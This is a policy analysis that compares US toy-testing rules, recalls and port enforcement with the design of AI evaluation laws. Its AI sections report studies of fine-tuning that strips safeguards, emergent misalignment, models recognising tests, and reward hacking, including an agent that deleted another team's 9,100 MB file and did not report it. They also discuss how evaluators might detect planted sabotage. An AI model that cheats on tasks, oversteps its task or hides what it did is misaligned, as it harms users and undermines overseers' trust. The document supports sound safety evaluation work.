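Small toy makers depend on parents trusting toys, so it is reasonable to expect them to pay something towards keeping that trust, even if they did not cause the recalls, which mostly involved large companies. But the defenders' argument does not justify charging every product the same amount, because a company benefits from that trust in proportion to how many toys it sells. The maker of a mass-market toy benefits far more than the maker of a doll with 100 buyers, even if both toys cost the same to test.

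## Exemptions and thresholds for small firms

After 2008, Congress and the CPSC made changes to reduce the cost of testing, which was most burdensome for toys that sold in small numbers. They excused the smallest firms from some outside tests, exempted materials that reliably meet the limits, and let firms test a part once and use the result for many products.

| Change | Year | Example of the saving |
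|---|---|---|
| Small batch registry | 2011 | From $1,114 to $102 per round of tests for the CPSC's hypothetical $4 toy |
| Component part testing | 2011 | From an expected $1 million to about $50,000 per testing cycle for one maker of wooden toys |
| No heavy-metal test for unfinished wood | 2016 | $60 to $190 per test |
| No phthalate test for certain plastics | 2017 | $100 to $350 per test at 2011 prices |

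### The 2011 amendment

The registry came from H.R. 2715, which became law on August 12, 2011 as U.S. Congress' *Public Law 112-28* (2011). The law also fixed several problems that had little to do with firm size. It applied the new lead limit of 100 parts per million only to products made after the limit took effect, so shops did not have to remove existing stock as they had in February 2009. It exempted off-highway vehicles from the lead limits, which ended the dispute over tire valves. It also set a looser limit of 300 parts per million for metal bicycle parts and exempted most secondhand children's products from the lead limits.

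Other products could now qualify for an exception if they needed lead to work, children were unlikely to put them in their mouths, and the exception would cause no measurable increase in a child's blood lead. The test in the 2008 Act had been stricter.

### The small batch registry

A firm could register only if its revenue from all consumer products in the previous year was no more than $1 million, including the revenue of any company that controlled it or that it controlled. The relief covered a product only if the firm had made no more than 7,500 units of it that year. Congress tied the revenue limit to inflation but not the unit limit. For 2026, the revenue limit is $1,480,296, based on 2025 revenue, according to CPSC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Firms must register every year, and CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturer's Registry Information* links to a public list that retailers can check.

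A registered firm must still send its products to an accepted laboratory for some tests, which the CPSC calls Group A. The statute on govinfo lists them:

- lead in paint
- small parts
- lead in children's metal jewelry
- the rules for cribs, pacifiers, baby bouncers and walkers, and other durable products for infants and toddlers

All other rules fall into Group B. For these, a registered firm can test the product itself, use a laboratory that the CPSC has not accepted or rely on a supplier's written assurance, as CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturers and Third Party Testing* explains. If it can't get evidence in any of these ways, it must pay an accepted laboratory to test the product. The firm must still issue a Children's Product Certificate for every product.

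For some toys, this removes outside testing altogether. An unpainted wooden toy for children over three, with no wheels, might need only a certificate and an age label. John Greco, the maker of wooden airplanes, could probably have tested them in his own workshop if his sales were under the limits and the airplanes were not for younger children.

Group A covers most of the hazards behind the recalls of 2006 and 2007, but it leaves out magnets. A registered firm could therefore sell a magnetic toy for older children based on its own test. Congress took most of the list from the 2008 Act's timetable, which had left magnets and most of F963 for later. This was convenient, but it meant that magnets, the hazard in Mattel's largest recall, got less outside scrutiny than pacifiers. The CPSC can withdraw the relief for any rule, after a hearing, if outside testing is reasonably necessary for safety.

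### Materials that need no test

The CPSC decided in 2009 that wood, most textiles and some other materials did not need a laboratory test for lead. This saved manufacturers less than it might have, because F963 also limits seven other heavy elements in toys, such as arsenic and mercury. Laboratories usually measure all eight in one test, so a manufacturer still paid full price for that test unless the CPSC could rule out every element.

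The CPSC hired a contractor to search the scientific literature on unfinished wood (Federal Register, 2015). The contractor found that trees growing in contaminated soil can take up heavy elements, and that roots, shoots and leaves sometimes exceed the limits for toys. But no study found a tree trunk that exceeded any of those limits. Loggers remove the branches before wood reaches a sawmill, so the agency exempted wood from trunks. It did not exempt bamboo, beeswax, cotton, wool or paper, because there was too little evidence on them.

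In a rough calculation, CPSC staff showed that manufacturers would save $1 million a year (8,000 × $125) if 10% of the roughly 80,000 kinds of toys on the market contained wood that would otherwise need a $125 test. Staff had counted the toys on Amazon and chosen the 10% only as an example, so the true figure could be quite different.

The exemption from testing wood for heavy elements does not apply if the wood has a stain, preservative or other treatment that could add them. Untreated wood must still meet the limits on those elements, and the toy still needs its mechanical tests. One commenter called the CPSC's standard of evidence "unreasonably high" and accused it of tolerating almost no risk. The agency replied that Congress had allowed it to cut testing costs only in ways consistent with assuring compliance.

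The CPSC later exempted other materials. Its *Prohibition of Children's Toys and Child Care Articles Containing Specified Phthalates* exempts certain plastics from phthalate tests, which were among the most expensive. The Toy Association welcomed this as "much-needed relief", particularly for small companies, in its *Comments to CPSC on Reducing Regulatory Burdens for Toys* (2017). The CPSC also exempted particleboard and similar products in *Children's Products, Children's Toys, and Child Care Articles*, and some unfinished manufactured fibers in *Children's Toys and Child Care Articles* (2020).

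The agency also accepts some cheaper test methods. Under certain conditions, a laboratory can combine several colors of the same material in a single test, according to CPSC's *Selecting a Third Party Laboratory*.

### Testing a part once

Component part testing helps firms that use the same materials in many products. According to CPSC's *Third Party Testing of Children's Products*, a manufacturer can base its certificate on a test of a part or on a supplier's certificate for that part. It can also rely on another firm's test or certificate for the whole product. The records must show who had each part tested. Each firm that certifies or tests a part must also attest that nothing happened to the part in its custody that would change the test result, such as contamination from its machines.

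The maker of wooden toys and gifts that had expected to pay $1 million per testing cycle told the CPSC that component part testing had cut the cost to about $50,000, or roughly $50 per product. For one product that sold fewer than 100 units a year, the cost fell from $2,000 to $200 or less. These figures are the company's own, and the $1 million was a forecast. But a 95% reduction is plausible for a firm like this, because if 100 toys use the same batch of paint, one paint test can replace 100.

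The method works best when products differ only in their decoration. The same company could put a custom decoration on a standard base and test only what was new. It works badly when the structure changes, because a laboratory has to drop and pull the finished product to see whether it breaks. A custom crib with an unusual frame needs its own structural tests even if all its wood and paint have already passed.

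Retailers can also reject the results. A member of The Toy Association had to spend more than $1,000 repeating mechanical tests on one product because a retailer rejected an 11-day-old report from another accepted laboratory. The retailer would not accept valid reports on the component parts either.

### Firms that gained little

About 2,300 businesses registered as small batch manufacturers in 2019. The CPSC had estimated in 2011 that testing would affect tens of thousands of small businesses, so probably no more than about a tenth of them registered. Some of the others may not have needed to, because their materials were already exempt.

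Many small firms were too large to qualify for the registry. A manufacturer with 300 employees officially counts as small, but its revenue would almost certainly exceed the registry's limit. The middle firm in the CPSC's example, with revenue of $4 million, also exceeds it.

The unit limit leaves a similar gap. On the CPSC's assumptions, a $4 toy has to sell about 23,000 units a year for its profit to cover testing, but the relief ends at 7,500. A firm that sells 15,000 has to pay for every test and loses money on the toy. Relief that shrank gradually as sales grew would have avoided this but been more complicated to administer.

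For imported toys, both the importer and the foreign manufacturer must be under the limits. EuroSource, the importer that gave up on handmade German dolls, asked the CPSC to count only the American company's revenue, but the agency said it had no power to do so. EuroSource's estimate of its testing costs already accounted for component part testing, so that did not help enough either.

Other firms did not understand the relief available to them. One home-based business asked to rely on paint tests up to a year old, which the rules already allowed for the same batch of paint. Another commenter complained that no single document listed which materials were exempt from which tests. The exemptions were mainly meant to help firms that can't afford to pay someone to work this out, as a large company can.

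### Less proof, but the same limits

The registry, the material exemptions and component part testing all changed how a firm proves that a toy is safe, without changing the safety limits. A doll with too much phthalate in its plastic is illegal whether a registered firm or Mattel sells it. But Congress did loosen the lead limits themselves for vehicles, bicycles and secondhand goods.

Unfinished wood is exempt from heavy-metal testing because there is good evidence that it would pass. A painted train doesn't need a second paint test because a laboratory has already tested the paint. But small batch firms get relief because they can't afford the tests, and their toys are not necessarily safer. The limit of 7,500 units only restricts how many children could be exposed to an unsafe toy.

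An AI law could also apply the same safety limits to every developer but require less evidence where the risk is low. It would then need a way to identify low-risk models, which current laws mostly do indirectly.

| Rule | Training compute | Developer's revenue | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Above $500 million a year for the fuller duties | Not used |
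| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Above $500 million a year for the fuller duties | Not used |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk | Not used | The Commission can designate a model partly on this basis |
| Executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Not used | Not used | A classified benchmark of hacking ability |

Under SB 53, any developer of a model above the compute threshold must publish basic information when it releases the model. The duties on safety frameworks and risk assessments apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The three bills in Congress would also need some measure of capability, particularly the SAFE AI Act, since a regulator can't limit how fast capabilities grow without measuring them.

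A revenue threshold is easy to check and protects start-ups from costs they can't afford, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A small toy firm loses its relief once it makes more than 7,500 units of a toy, whereas a start-up with no revenue can release a model that millions of people download. Revenue should therefore affect how much paperwork a developer has to do, but not whether anyone tests its model for the most serious dangers. The toy rules treat Group A requirements this way, since even a firm with $10,000 in sales must have its paint tested for lead.

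A threshold can also vary with the hazard. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, generally applied its reporting rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

### Why training compute is a weakening proxy

Compute became a popular threshold because developers can estimate it before training, and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier.

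If Kaplan counts compute as SB 53 does, including later fine-tuning, those models were not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic would still have had to follow its safety framework if it had ever trained a model above the threshold, but would not have had to publish a report on each smaller one. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders may not know which models the law covers.

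*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations by using about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is well below even the EU's threshold. Training compute also doesn't reflect the effect of a larger reasoning budget, which can make a model more capable after training.

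Congress dealt with a simpler version of this problem by tying the small batch revenue limit to inflation, which has raised it by 48% since 2011. A compute threshold would have to fall by about 83% a year to keep covering models of the same ability. A law could schedule that decline, but nobody knows whether efficiency will keep improving at that rate. A falling threshold would also cover more and more developers, including some that use their compute badly and produce weak models.

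A threshold based on measured capability would be closer to what matters, but a regulator would have to test models to learn which ones need testing. Toy laboratories handle a similar problem by starting with a cheap X-ray test. For uniform nonmetal parts, they can rely on that test if it finds less than 70 parts per million of lead, well under the limit of 100. If the result is higher, they may have to do the slower chemical analysis.

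Similarly, a rule could require AI developers to run a short set of automatic tests for hacking and biological knowledge on any model above a low compute threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations at first. Only models that came near a danger threshold would need a full outside evaluation. The margin below that threshold would have to be wide, because a poor test setup can make a model look much weaker than it is. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so it remains a reasonable basis for choosing which models to screen.

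### What a serious evaluation costs

Unlike toy laboratories, AI evaluators generally do not publish price lists. Running the tests can be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the Zero Energy cyber range was $168. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks.

Those figures leave out most of the work in a full evaluation. Specialists have to design the tests, try to defeat the safeguards and decide what the results mean. If this took 20 people eight weeks, at $10,000 per person per week including overheads, and computing and outside experts cost another $400,000, the total would be $2 million. These numbers are illustrative, and a biology study that tests whether a model helps people in a laboratory could cost more.

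| Developer | Yearly revenue | Cost of one $2 million evaluation as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.003% |
| A developer at SB 53's revenue threshold | $500 million | 0.4% |
| A small company with its own model | $5 million | 40% |

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). At that rate, it takes in the $2 million cost of a full evaluation about every 16 minutes. CPSC staff treat a testing cost above 1% of revenue as potentially significant for a small business. A developer at SB 53's threshold could pay for two full evaluations a year without exceeding 1%, and Anthropic could pay for hundreds. The largest developers therefore have more reason to object to the delay testing causes than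 to its price.

The small company is in a worse position than the smallest toy firm in the CPSC's example, which would spend 15.6% of its revenue on testing. Screening would help the small company most. If the short tests cost $20,000 and showed that its model was far from any danger threshold, the company would spend 0.4% of its revenue on testing.

### Sharing the tests of a base model

Most companies that sell AI products adapt someone else's model, so the developer of the base model could pay for one full evaluation and share the results with them. Suppose 200 companies adapt the same model. Separate evaluations at $2 million each would cost $400 million. One shared evaluation, followed by a $20,000 check of each adapted version, would cost $6 million in total.

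This should work well when a company adds only a system prompt or a set of reference documents. Such an addition leaves the tested part unchanged, like a new decoration on a standard toy, so a short check can cover what is new. Added tools would need a longer check.

Fine-tuning is more like changing the frame of a crib, because it alters the model itself. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, but less. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Both experiments used older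 models. Newer ones may be more robust, but a supplier would need evidence of that before its customers could rely on the original tests.

Compute is an especially poor measure of which modifications matter. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The ten-example attack used a tiny fraction of that threshold.

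It would be better to test the base model with its safeguards removed. If the model is still far from every danger threshold, a customer that accidentally weakens the safeguards has not created a serious new risk. The customer's version could then be exempt from the full evaluation, just as unfinished wood is exempt from the heavy-metal test. The exemption would end if the customer trained the model on something hazardous, such as detailed virology data, just as wood loses its exemption when it is treated with a preservative.

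If the base model is dangerous without its safeguards, every fine-tuned version needs a new test of those safeguards. The hospital company in the Heron example could reuse the hacking and biology results if its medical records added no dangerous knowledge, but it would have to show that its version still refused dangerous requests. It would also have to attest that it had not changed the model since that test, as a toy maker does for a tested part.

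## Whether toys became safer

US toy recalls fell sharply after 2008. Most of the fall came before most of the testing, although supporters of the 2008 Act often credit its testing rules. The case that testing made toys safer is much stronger for lead than for other hazards.

### Toy recalls since 2008

The recall figures below come from the CPSC, as reported by Guie in *CPSC Issues New Report on Toy Safety System Effectiveness*. The last column is the difference between the other two.

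| Fiscal year | Toy recalls | Recalls for lead | Recalls for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 172 | 19 | 153 |
| 2009 | 50 | 14 | 36 |
| 2010 | 46 | 3 | 43 |
| 2011 | 34 | 4 | 30 |
| 2012 | 38 | 3 | 35 |
| 2013 | 31 | 0 | 31 |

Federal fiscal 2008 ran from October 2007 through September 2008, so the series leaves out the Thomas trains and most of Mattel's 2007 recalls.

Other organizations get different numbers because they count different things. The Consumer Federation of America, which supports the Act, counted 107 toy recalls in 2007 and 15 in 2017. Across all children's products, it counted 109 recalls for lead in 2007 and one in 2017. What counts as one recall can also vary. Mattel recalled five kinds of toy on August 14, 2007, which could count as one recall or five.

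Toy recalls have not kept falling. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) found that the number had been roughly the same for four years. Deseret News reported that What to Expect, a parenting resource, counted 145 recalls of baby and children's products in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2015. About a quarter of these, or roughly 36, were for toys other than ride-on toys. That is close to the CPSC's figures for 2011 to 2013, although the two counts may define toys differently.

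### Why testing explains little of the fall

Toy recalls fell by 71% between fiscal 2008 and fiscal 2009. Outside testing for lead paint and small parts began during fiscal 2009, but the CPSC did not enforce outside testing to F963 until the end of 2011. Recalls then hardly changed, with 34 in fiscal 2011, 38 in 2012 and 31 in 2013. Toys made before the deadline were still on sale, which may have delayed the effect, but most of the fall in recalls came before it.

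One likely cause is that fiscal 2008 was an unusual year. After the summer of 2007, companies and the CPSC had good reason to look harder at toys already in shops, and they probably found problems they would otherwise have missed. Once they had recalled those toys, the count would have fallen even without a new law.

Companies also had commercial reasons to be more careful. Toys "R" Us had said it would make suppliers certify tests for every batch. After several recalls in three months, Mattel needed to check its suppliers' paint more closely whether or not Congress acted. Parents had bought fewer toys at Christmas 2007, even from companies with no recalls, so the rest of the industry had a similar incentive. The recession may have reduced recalls too, if companies introduced fewer new toys.

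The CPSC credited "safety-conscious steps taken by many toy makers and sellers" as well as the new rules, which included much more than testing. The Consumer Federation of America, a strong supporter of the Act, attributes most of the fall in recalls from 107 to 15 to the combination of the binding toy standard and the testing requirement.

Recalls are also a poor measure of how safe toys are, because the number of recalls depends on both how many unsafe toys are on sale and what share of them somebody finds. If shops sell 1,000 kinds of unsafe toy and the CPSC finds 5% of them, there will be 50 recalls. If the number of unsafe kinds halves and the CPSC finds 10%, there will still be 50. Murray and colleagues add that the count depends on companies' cooperation, since virtually all recalls are voluntary.

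As a result, people can read almost any change in recalls as good news. In 2011 the CPSC presented falling recalls as a sign that stronger rules were working. When recalls of children's products rose in 2025, its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, attributed the increase to stronger enforcement. Both explanations may be right. In What to Expect's analysis, the share of recalls that mentioned a violation of a standard rose from 21% in 2015 to 73% in 2025, partly because there were more standards to violate.

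### Why lead is different

Lead recalls fell from 19 to 14 in fiscal 2009, then to 3 in fiscal 2010, the first full fiscal year of mandatory outside testing for lead paint. Recalls for other reasons fell from 153 to 36 in fiscal 2009, then rose to 43 in 2010. So the largest drop in lead recalls came after testing for lead paint began, while the drop in other recalls came before most of the testing for other hazards.

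The legal limits for lead also became stricter over this period, so if toys had stayed the same, more of them would have been illegal and lead recalls should have risen. The 1978 limit had not been enough on its own, since the toys with lead paint in 2007 already broke it. This makes it more likely that testing contributed to the fall in lead recalls.

The numbers are small, though, so the drop from 14 recalls to 3 could partly be chance. Parents and retailers also worried most about lead after 2007, so some of the improvement may have come from tests that retailers demanded. But based on the Consumer Federation's figures, the improvement appears to have lasted at least a decade, by which time the publicity had faded.

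Some toys still contain lead. Murray and colleagues report that in the first half of 2025 the CPSC issued 498 violation notices for toy shipments, including 65 for lead content and 11 for lead paint. The agency recommended seizing nearly two-thirds of the 498 shipments, so many of those toys probably never reached children.

### Injuries and deaths

Fewer injured children would be the best evidence that toys became safer, but total injuries show no clear improvement. *Toy-Related Deaths and Injuries Calendar Year 2023*, a CPSC staff report (Bragg, 2024), estimates that US emergency departments treated an average of 226,300 toy-related injuries a year from 2016 through 2023, with no statistically significant trend.

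This series starts eight years after the Act, so it cannot show what happened when testing began. Figures for children under 15 go back a little further. The CPSC estimated 181,500 injuries in 2010 and 192,000 in 2012, compared with Bragg's 167,500 for 2023. These estimates suggest a modest fall, especially since Bragg includes flotation toys, which earlier reports left out, but they come from a sample of hospitals and are imprecise. For 2023, Bragg estimates 231,700 injuries across all ages, with a standard deviation of about 12% of that figure, which gives a 95% range of about 177,000 to 286,000. A law that prevented 20,000 injuries a year might therefore not show up in the estimates at all.

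Many of the injuries also have little to do with faulty toys. Nonmotorized scooters accounted for 23% of them in 2023, more than any other specific kind of toy. A third of the injured were older than 12, the upper age limit for the testing rules. Bragg warns that a toy involved in an injury did not necessarily cause it. The figures leave out injuries that doctors treat elsewhere, which CPSC's *Death and Injury Report 2024* estimates with a separate model.

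The total can also hide a growing danger. Injuries in the miscellaneous category that includes water beads rose from 6,100 in 2019 to 14,800 in 2023, a statistically significant increase. About 6,000 of the 2023 injuries involved water beads, almost as many as the CPSC had estimated for the previous six years combined. Some of that increase may have occurred because hospitals recorded water beads more often as the danger became better known.

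Reported deaths are too few and too incomplete to show a trend. Bragg lists 9 children who died in 2021, 21 in 2022 and 10 in 2023, but the latest numbers usually rise as death certificates arrive. The CPSC first reported 11 deaths for 2022, then learned of seven more and added another three when it began to include flotation toys. In 2013, the agency also said deaths had fallen from 19 in 2010 to 17 in 2011 and 11 in 2012, but the last figure included only the deaths reported by then.

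### What a laboratory test can catch

The ten deaths reported for 2023 show why even perfect testing could not prevent every tragedy:

- Two children choked on bouncy balls. One ball was an inch wide, small enough to fail the small-parts test for children under three, but the boy who choked on it was four.
- Two babies, aged seven and eight months, choked on crayons. At least one of the crayons had broken.
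- Two children drowned while using flotation toys in swimming pools.
- Four-year-old twins suffocated in a wooden toy chest with the lid closed.
- A truck hit a six-year-old girl on a scooter in a crosswalk.
- A 10-month-old girl died after a water bead expanded and blocked her intestine.

A laboratory test could have helped most to prevent the water bead death, if the test for expanding toys had been sound. It might also have helped prevent the toy chest death, because a laboratory can check for air holes. The other deaths depended largely on the child's age, supervision or traffic.

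| Hazard | What a test before sale can do | Does the harm appear in injury figures? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead and phthalates | Measure the amount in each part | Rarely |
| Parts that break off | Drop, pull and twist the toy, then try the pieces in the cylinder | Yes |
| Magnets and water beads | Catch the danger once the standard has a sound test for it | Yes |
| A baby playing with an older child's toy | Little, because the required tests depend on the intended age | Yes |
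| Scooter accidents | Find a weak part, but not prevent careless riding or bad driving | Yes |

New kinds of toys can also introduce hazards that the standard does not cover. Murray and colleagues tried four toys with built-in AI chatbots. Some would discuss sexual topics at length or tell a child where to find matches or knives. A laboratory could test such a toy for lead, small parts and sharp edges without discovering these problems.

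Lead is the opposite case, because a laboratory can measure it easily but an emergency department will usually miss the harm. A child exposed to lead rarely has symptoms at first. The damage may appear years later as a lower IQ or learning and behavior problems. A blood test can detect the exposure but can't show whether it came from a toy, because children also absorb lead from old house paint, soil and water. Even if testing prevented a great deal of harm from lead, the injury figures would look much the same.

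### How much credit testing deserves

Outside testing probably reduced the amount of lead in toys, and this can reasonably be counted as a gain for children even without a matching fall in injuries. The testing explains little of the 71% drop in recalls. Its effect on choking, magnets and other physical hazards is uncertain, and these figures do not show that it reduced toy injuries overall.

A better measure would have been the share of toys that failed safety tests in a random sample bought from shops each year. Repeating the same tests before and after 2008 would have shown whether toys became safer, without relying on the number of recalls the CPSC announced. The results could not have fully separated the effect of mandatory testing from the effects of the Act's other changes, but they would have covered more than the unsafe toys that somebody happened to find.

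### What would count as a result for AI evaluation

This problem is harder for AI evaluation, because the harms that most worry regulators are rare or have never happened. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 5% a year, there would still be a 77% chance of avoiding one for five years (0.95⁵), so five years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence of whether testing worked.

Smaller incidents are more common, but counting them has the same weakness as counting recalls. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins by its models. It found the fourth later, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Stopping after the first search would have left the official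 count at three without making the models any safer.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived people. The list is useful for learning what can go wrong, but it cannot be used to calculate how often it does, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

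### METR's doubts about a reassuring report

Without a good count of actual harm, developers have to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that its models might have hidden abilities and might recognize tests more often than the company believes.

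On October 20, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Safety that depends on limited capabilities is fragile, since developers are working to make models more capable.

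The review called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Doubt about the methods is a more serious criticism than a single mistake. A test that would give a reassuring result whether or not the model was dangerous is like the old water bead test, which let dangerous beads through.

A regulator needs to know how often a test misses dangerous models, as well as whether a particular model passed. In a hypothetical case, a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and safe models always pass the test. If dangerous models also pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 18%, compared with about 2% if they pass just 10% of the time.

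METR's review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access for its next review, published in November, on the risks of using AI to automate AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risks had been low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A warning that comes months after a model crosses the threshold is much less useful, even if nothing bad happens in the meantime.

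### Comparing how often models cheat

It is easier to measure how often a model misbehaves on a fixed set of tasks. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to complete a task instead of doing it properly.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

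Cheating rates varied widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reported the highest rate, 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Unlike recall counts, these rates do not make a model look safer merely because nobody complained. The same outside group gives every model the same tests and counts every failure it detects. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them.

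The rates are still a limited guide to serious risk, partly because an average does not show where a problem lies. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8%, which might be reassuring or alarming depending on the scenario. A low rate on ordinary tasks also does not prove that a model would behave well when it had more to gain from cheating.

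Minor cheating may indicate worse problems where more is at stake, an argument quoted in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) cites Anthropic research from August, which found that models that learned to cheat during training later developed more serious misbehavior. This supports treating a high cheating rate as a warning, but it does not show that a model with a low rate is safe.

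Measured rates also depend on how testers define and look for cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passes when the models had no special instructions against it. Earlier audits found it in 0.3% of logs from one benchmark and in 3.4% of successful runs in another study. These figures measure shares of different things, so they are not directly comparable, but a developer could choose whichever method made its model look best. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

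Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Until there are, an improving score could mean that models are safer or only that they have become better at passing the tests.

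### Better ways to measure success

A regulator could combine several measures, since each has a different weakness.

| Measure for AI | Closest toy equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known incidents | Recalls | Depends on how hard people look |
| Cheating rate on fixed tasks | Failure rate in a laboratory | Models may behave differently in real use |
| Violations in a random sample of real tasks | Retests of toys bought at random from shops | Raises privacy concerns and may miss well-hidden violations |
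| Share of planted faults that testers find | Laboratory results on a sample with a known amount of lead | Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones |

Random samples of real tasks would show whether models that pass the tests also behave well after release. If models with high cheating rates cause more trouble in use, regulators can have more confidence in the test. If cheating rates are unrelated to trouble in use, the test needs replacing, even if it measures those rates precisely.

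Planting faults in models would address METR's doubt most directly. A separate team could train some models to hide a dangerous ability or sabotage certain tasks, mix them with ordinary models and ask evaluators to identify the altered ones. A clean result for a new model would be fairly reassuring if evaluators had found 19 out of 20 planted faults, but not if they had found only 5. Natural faults might be subtler, so this test would probably measure how well evaluators do under favorable conditions.

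An AI law should also be designed so that its effects are easier to measure. The comparison between lead and other toy recalls is possible only because outside testing for lead paint began three years before the CPSC enforced outside testing to F963. An AI regulator could measure all the main risks before any requirement started, then phase in mandatory testing one risk at a time. If hacking safeguards improved soon after hacking tests became mandatory, while biological safeguards improved only after their own tests began, it would be much easier to attribute the improvements to the law. With only about five frontier developers, the comparison would be rough, so the regulator should also record each time a test led a developer to delay, restrict or retrain a model.

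## Gaps in enforcement

Mandatory testing helps only if untested toys have trouble reaching customers. Imports made up 98% of the dolls, toys and games sold in the United States in fiscal 2024, according to GAO, and 83% of those imports came from China. The CPSC therefore has its best chance to stop untested toys at the port, before families buy them.

### A shipment through a US port

Suppose a container of painted toy cars arrives at a seaport. The importer files entry documents that list the goods' origin, weight, value and 10-digit tariff code, which identifies the type of product, with US Customs and Border Protection. A CPSC computer system uses this information to calculate a risk score for the container.

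Investigators can select shipments by their scores or in other ways. At a national center in Washington, CPSC and customs staff look for high-risk shipments in trade and law enforcement data, and ports automatically hold most of the shipments the staff pick. These account for a quarter to a third of the CPSC's port examinations. Customs officers at the port refer other shipments, and investigators also use what they know about particular importers. At airports and land crossings, investigators mostly rely on automatic holds, because cargo there moves quickly and may leave while they are off duty.

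If the port holds the toy cars, investigators open the boxes and scan the cars with handheld devices that detect lead, other heavy metals and phthalates. They also check for a Children's Product Certificate and a laboratory's test report. When GAO did its review, importers had 24 hours to produce a missing certificate and did not always do so. Investigators had five business days to decide whether to hold the shipment longer.

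If the cars fail the scan or have no paperwork, investigators may send samples to the CPSC's own laboratory. If the laboratory confirms a violation, the CPSC asks customs to seize and destroy the cars or return them to the importer. Customs may also release the shipment if the importer agrees to fix the problem.

This process suits lead better than mechanical hazards. A scanner can show that paint contains too much lead, but not whether a wheel will come off when a child drops the car.

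### How many shipments investigators examine

About 140 million shipments of children's products entered the country in fiscal 2024. Roughly 137 million appear to have been parcels worth less than $800 each. The CPSC examined about 66,000 shipments that year, but that number covers all consumer products, so the percentages below are upper limits.

| Type of shipment | Shipments of children's products | Examinations of all consumer products | Largest possible share examined |
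|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value parcels | 137 million | 13,966 | 0.01% |
| Other shipments | About 3 million | 51,893 | About 2% |
| All shipments | About 140 million | 65,859 | 0.05% |

The share of toys examined may be higher than the share of shipments, because a container can hold thousands of toys and a parcel may hold only one. The CPSC also aims its examinations at risky shipments. It examined 92% of the high-risk imports it tracks, above its target of 85%. The larger problem is that shipments nobody has identified as risky will almost certainly go through unopened.

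Limited port coverage adds to this problem. In August 2025 the CPSC had staff at 23 of the country's 328 ports. Its investigators sometimes examine shipments at other ports, but an importer that wants to avoid them can try the many ports where the agency has no staff.

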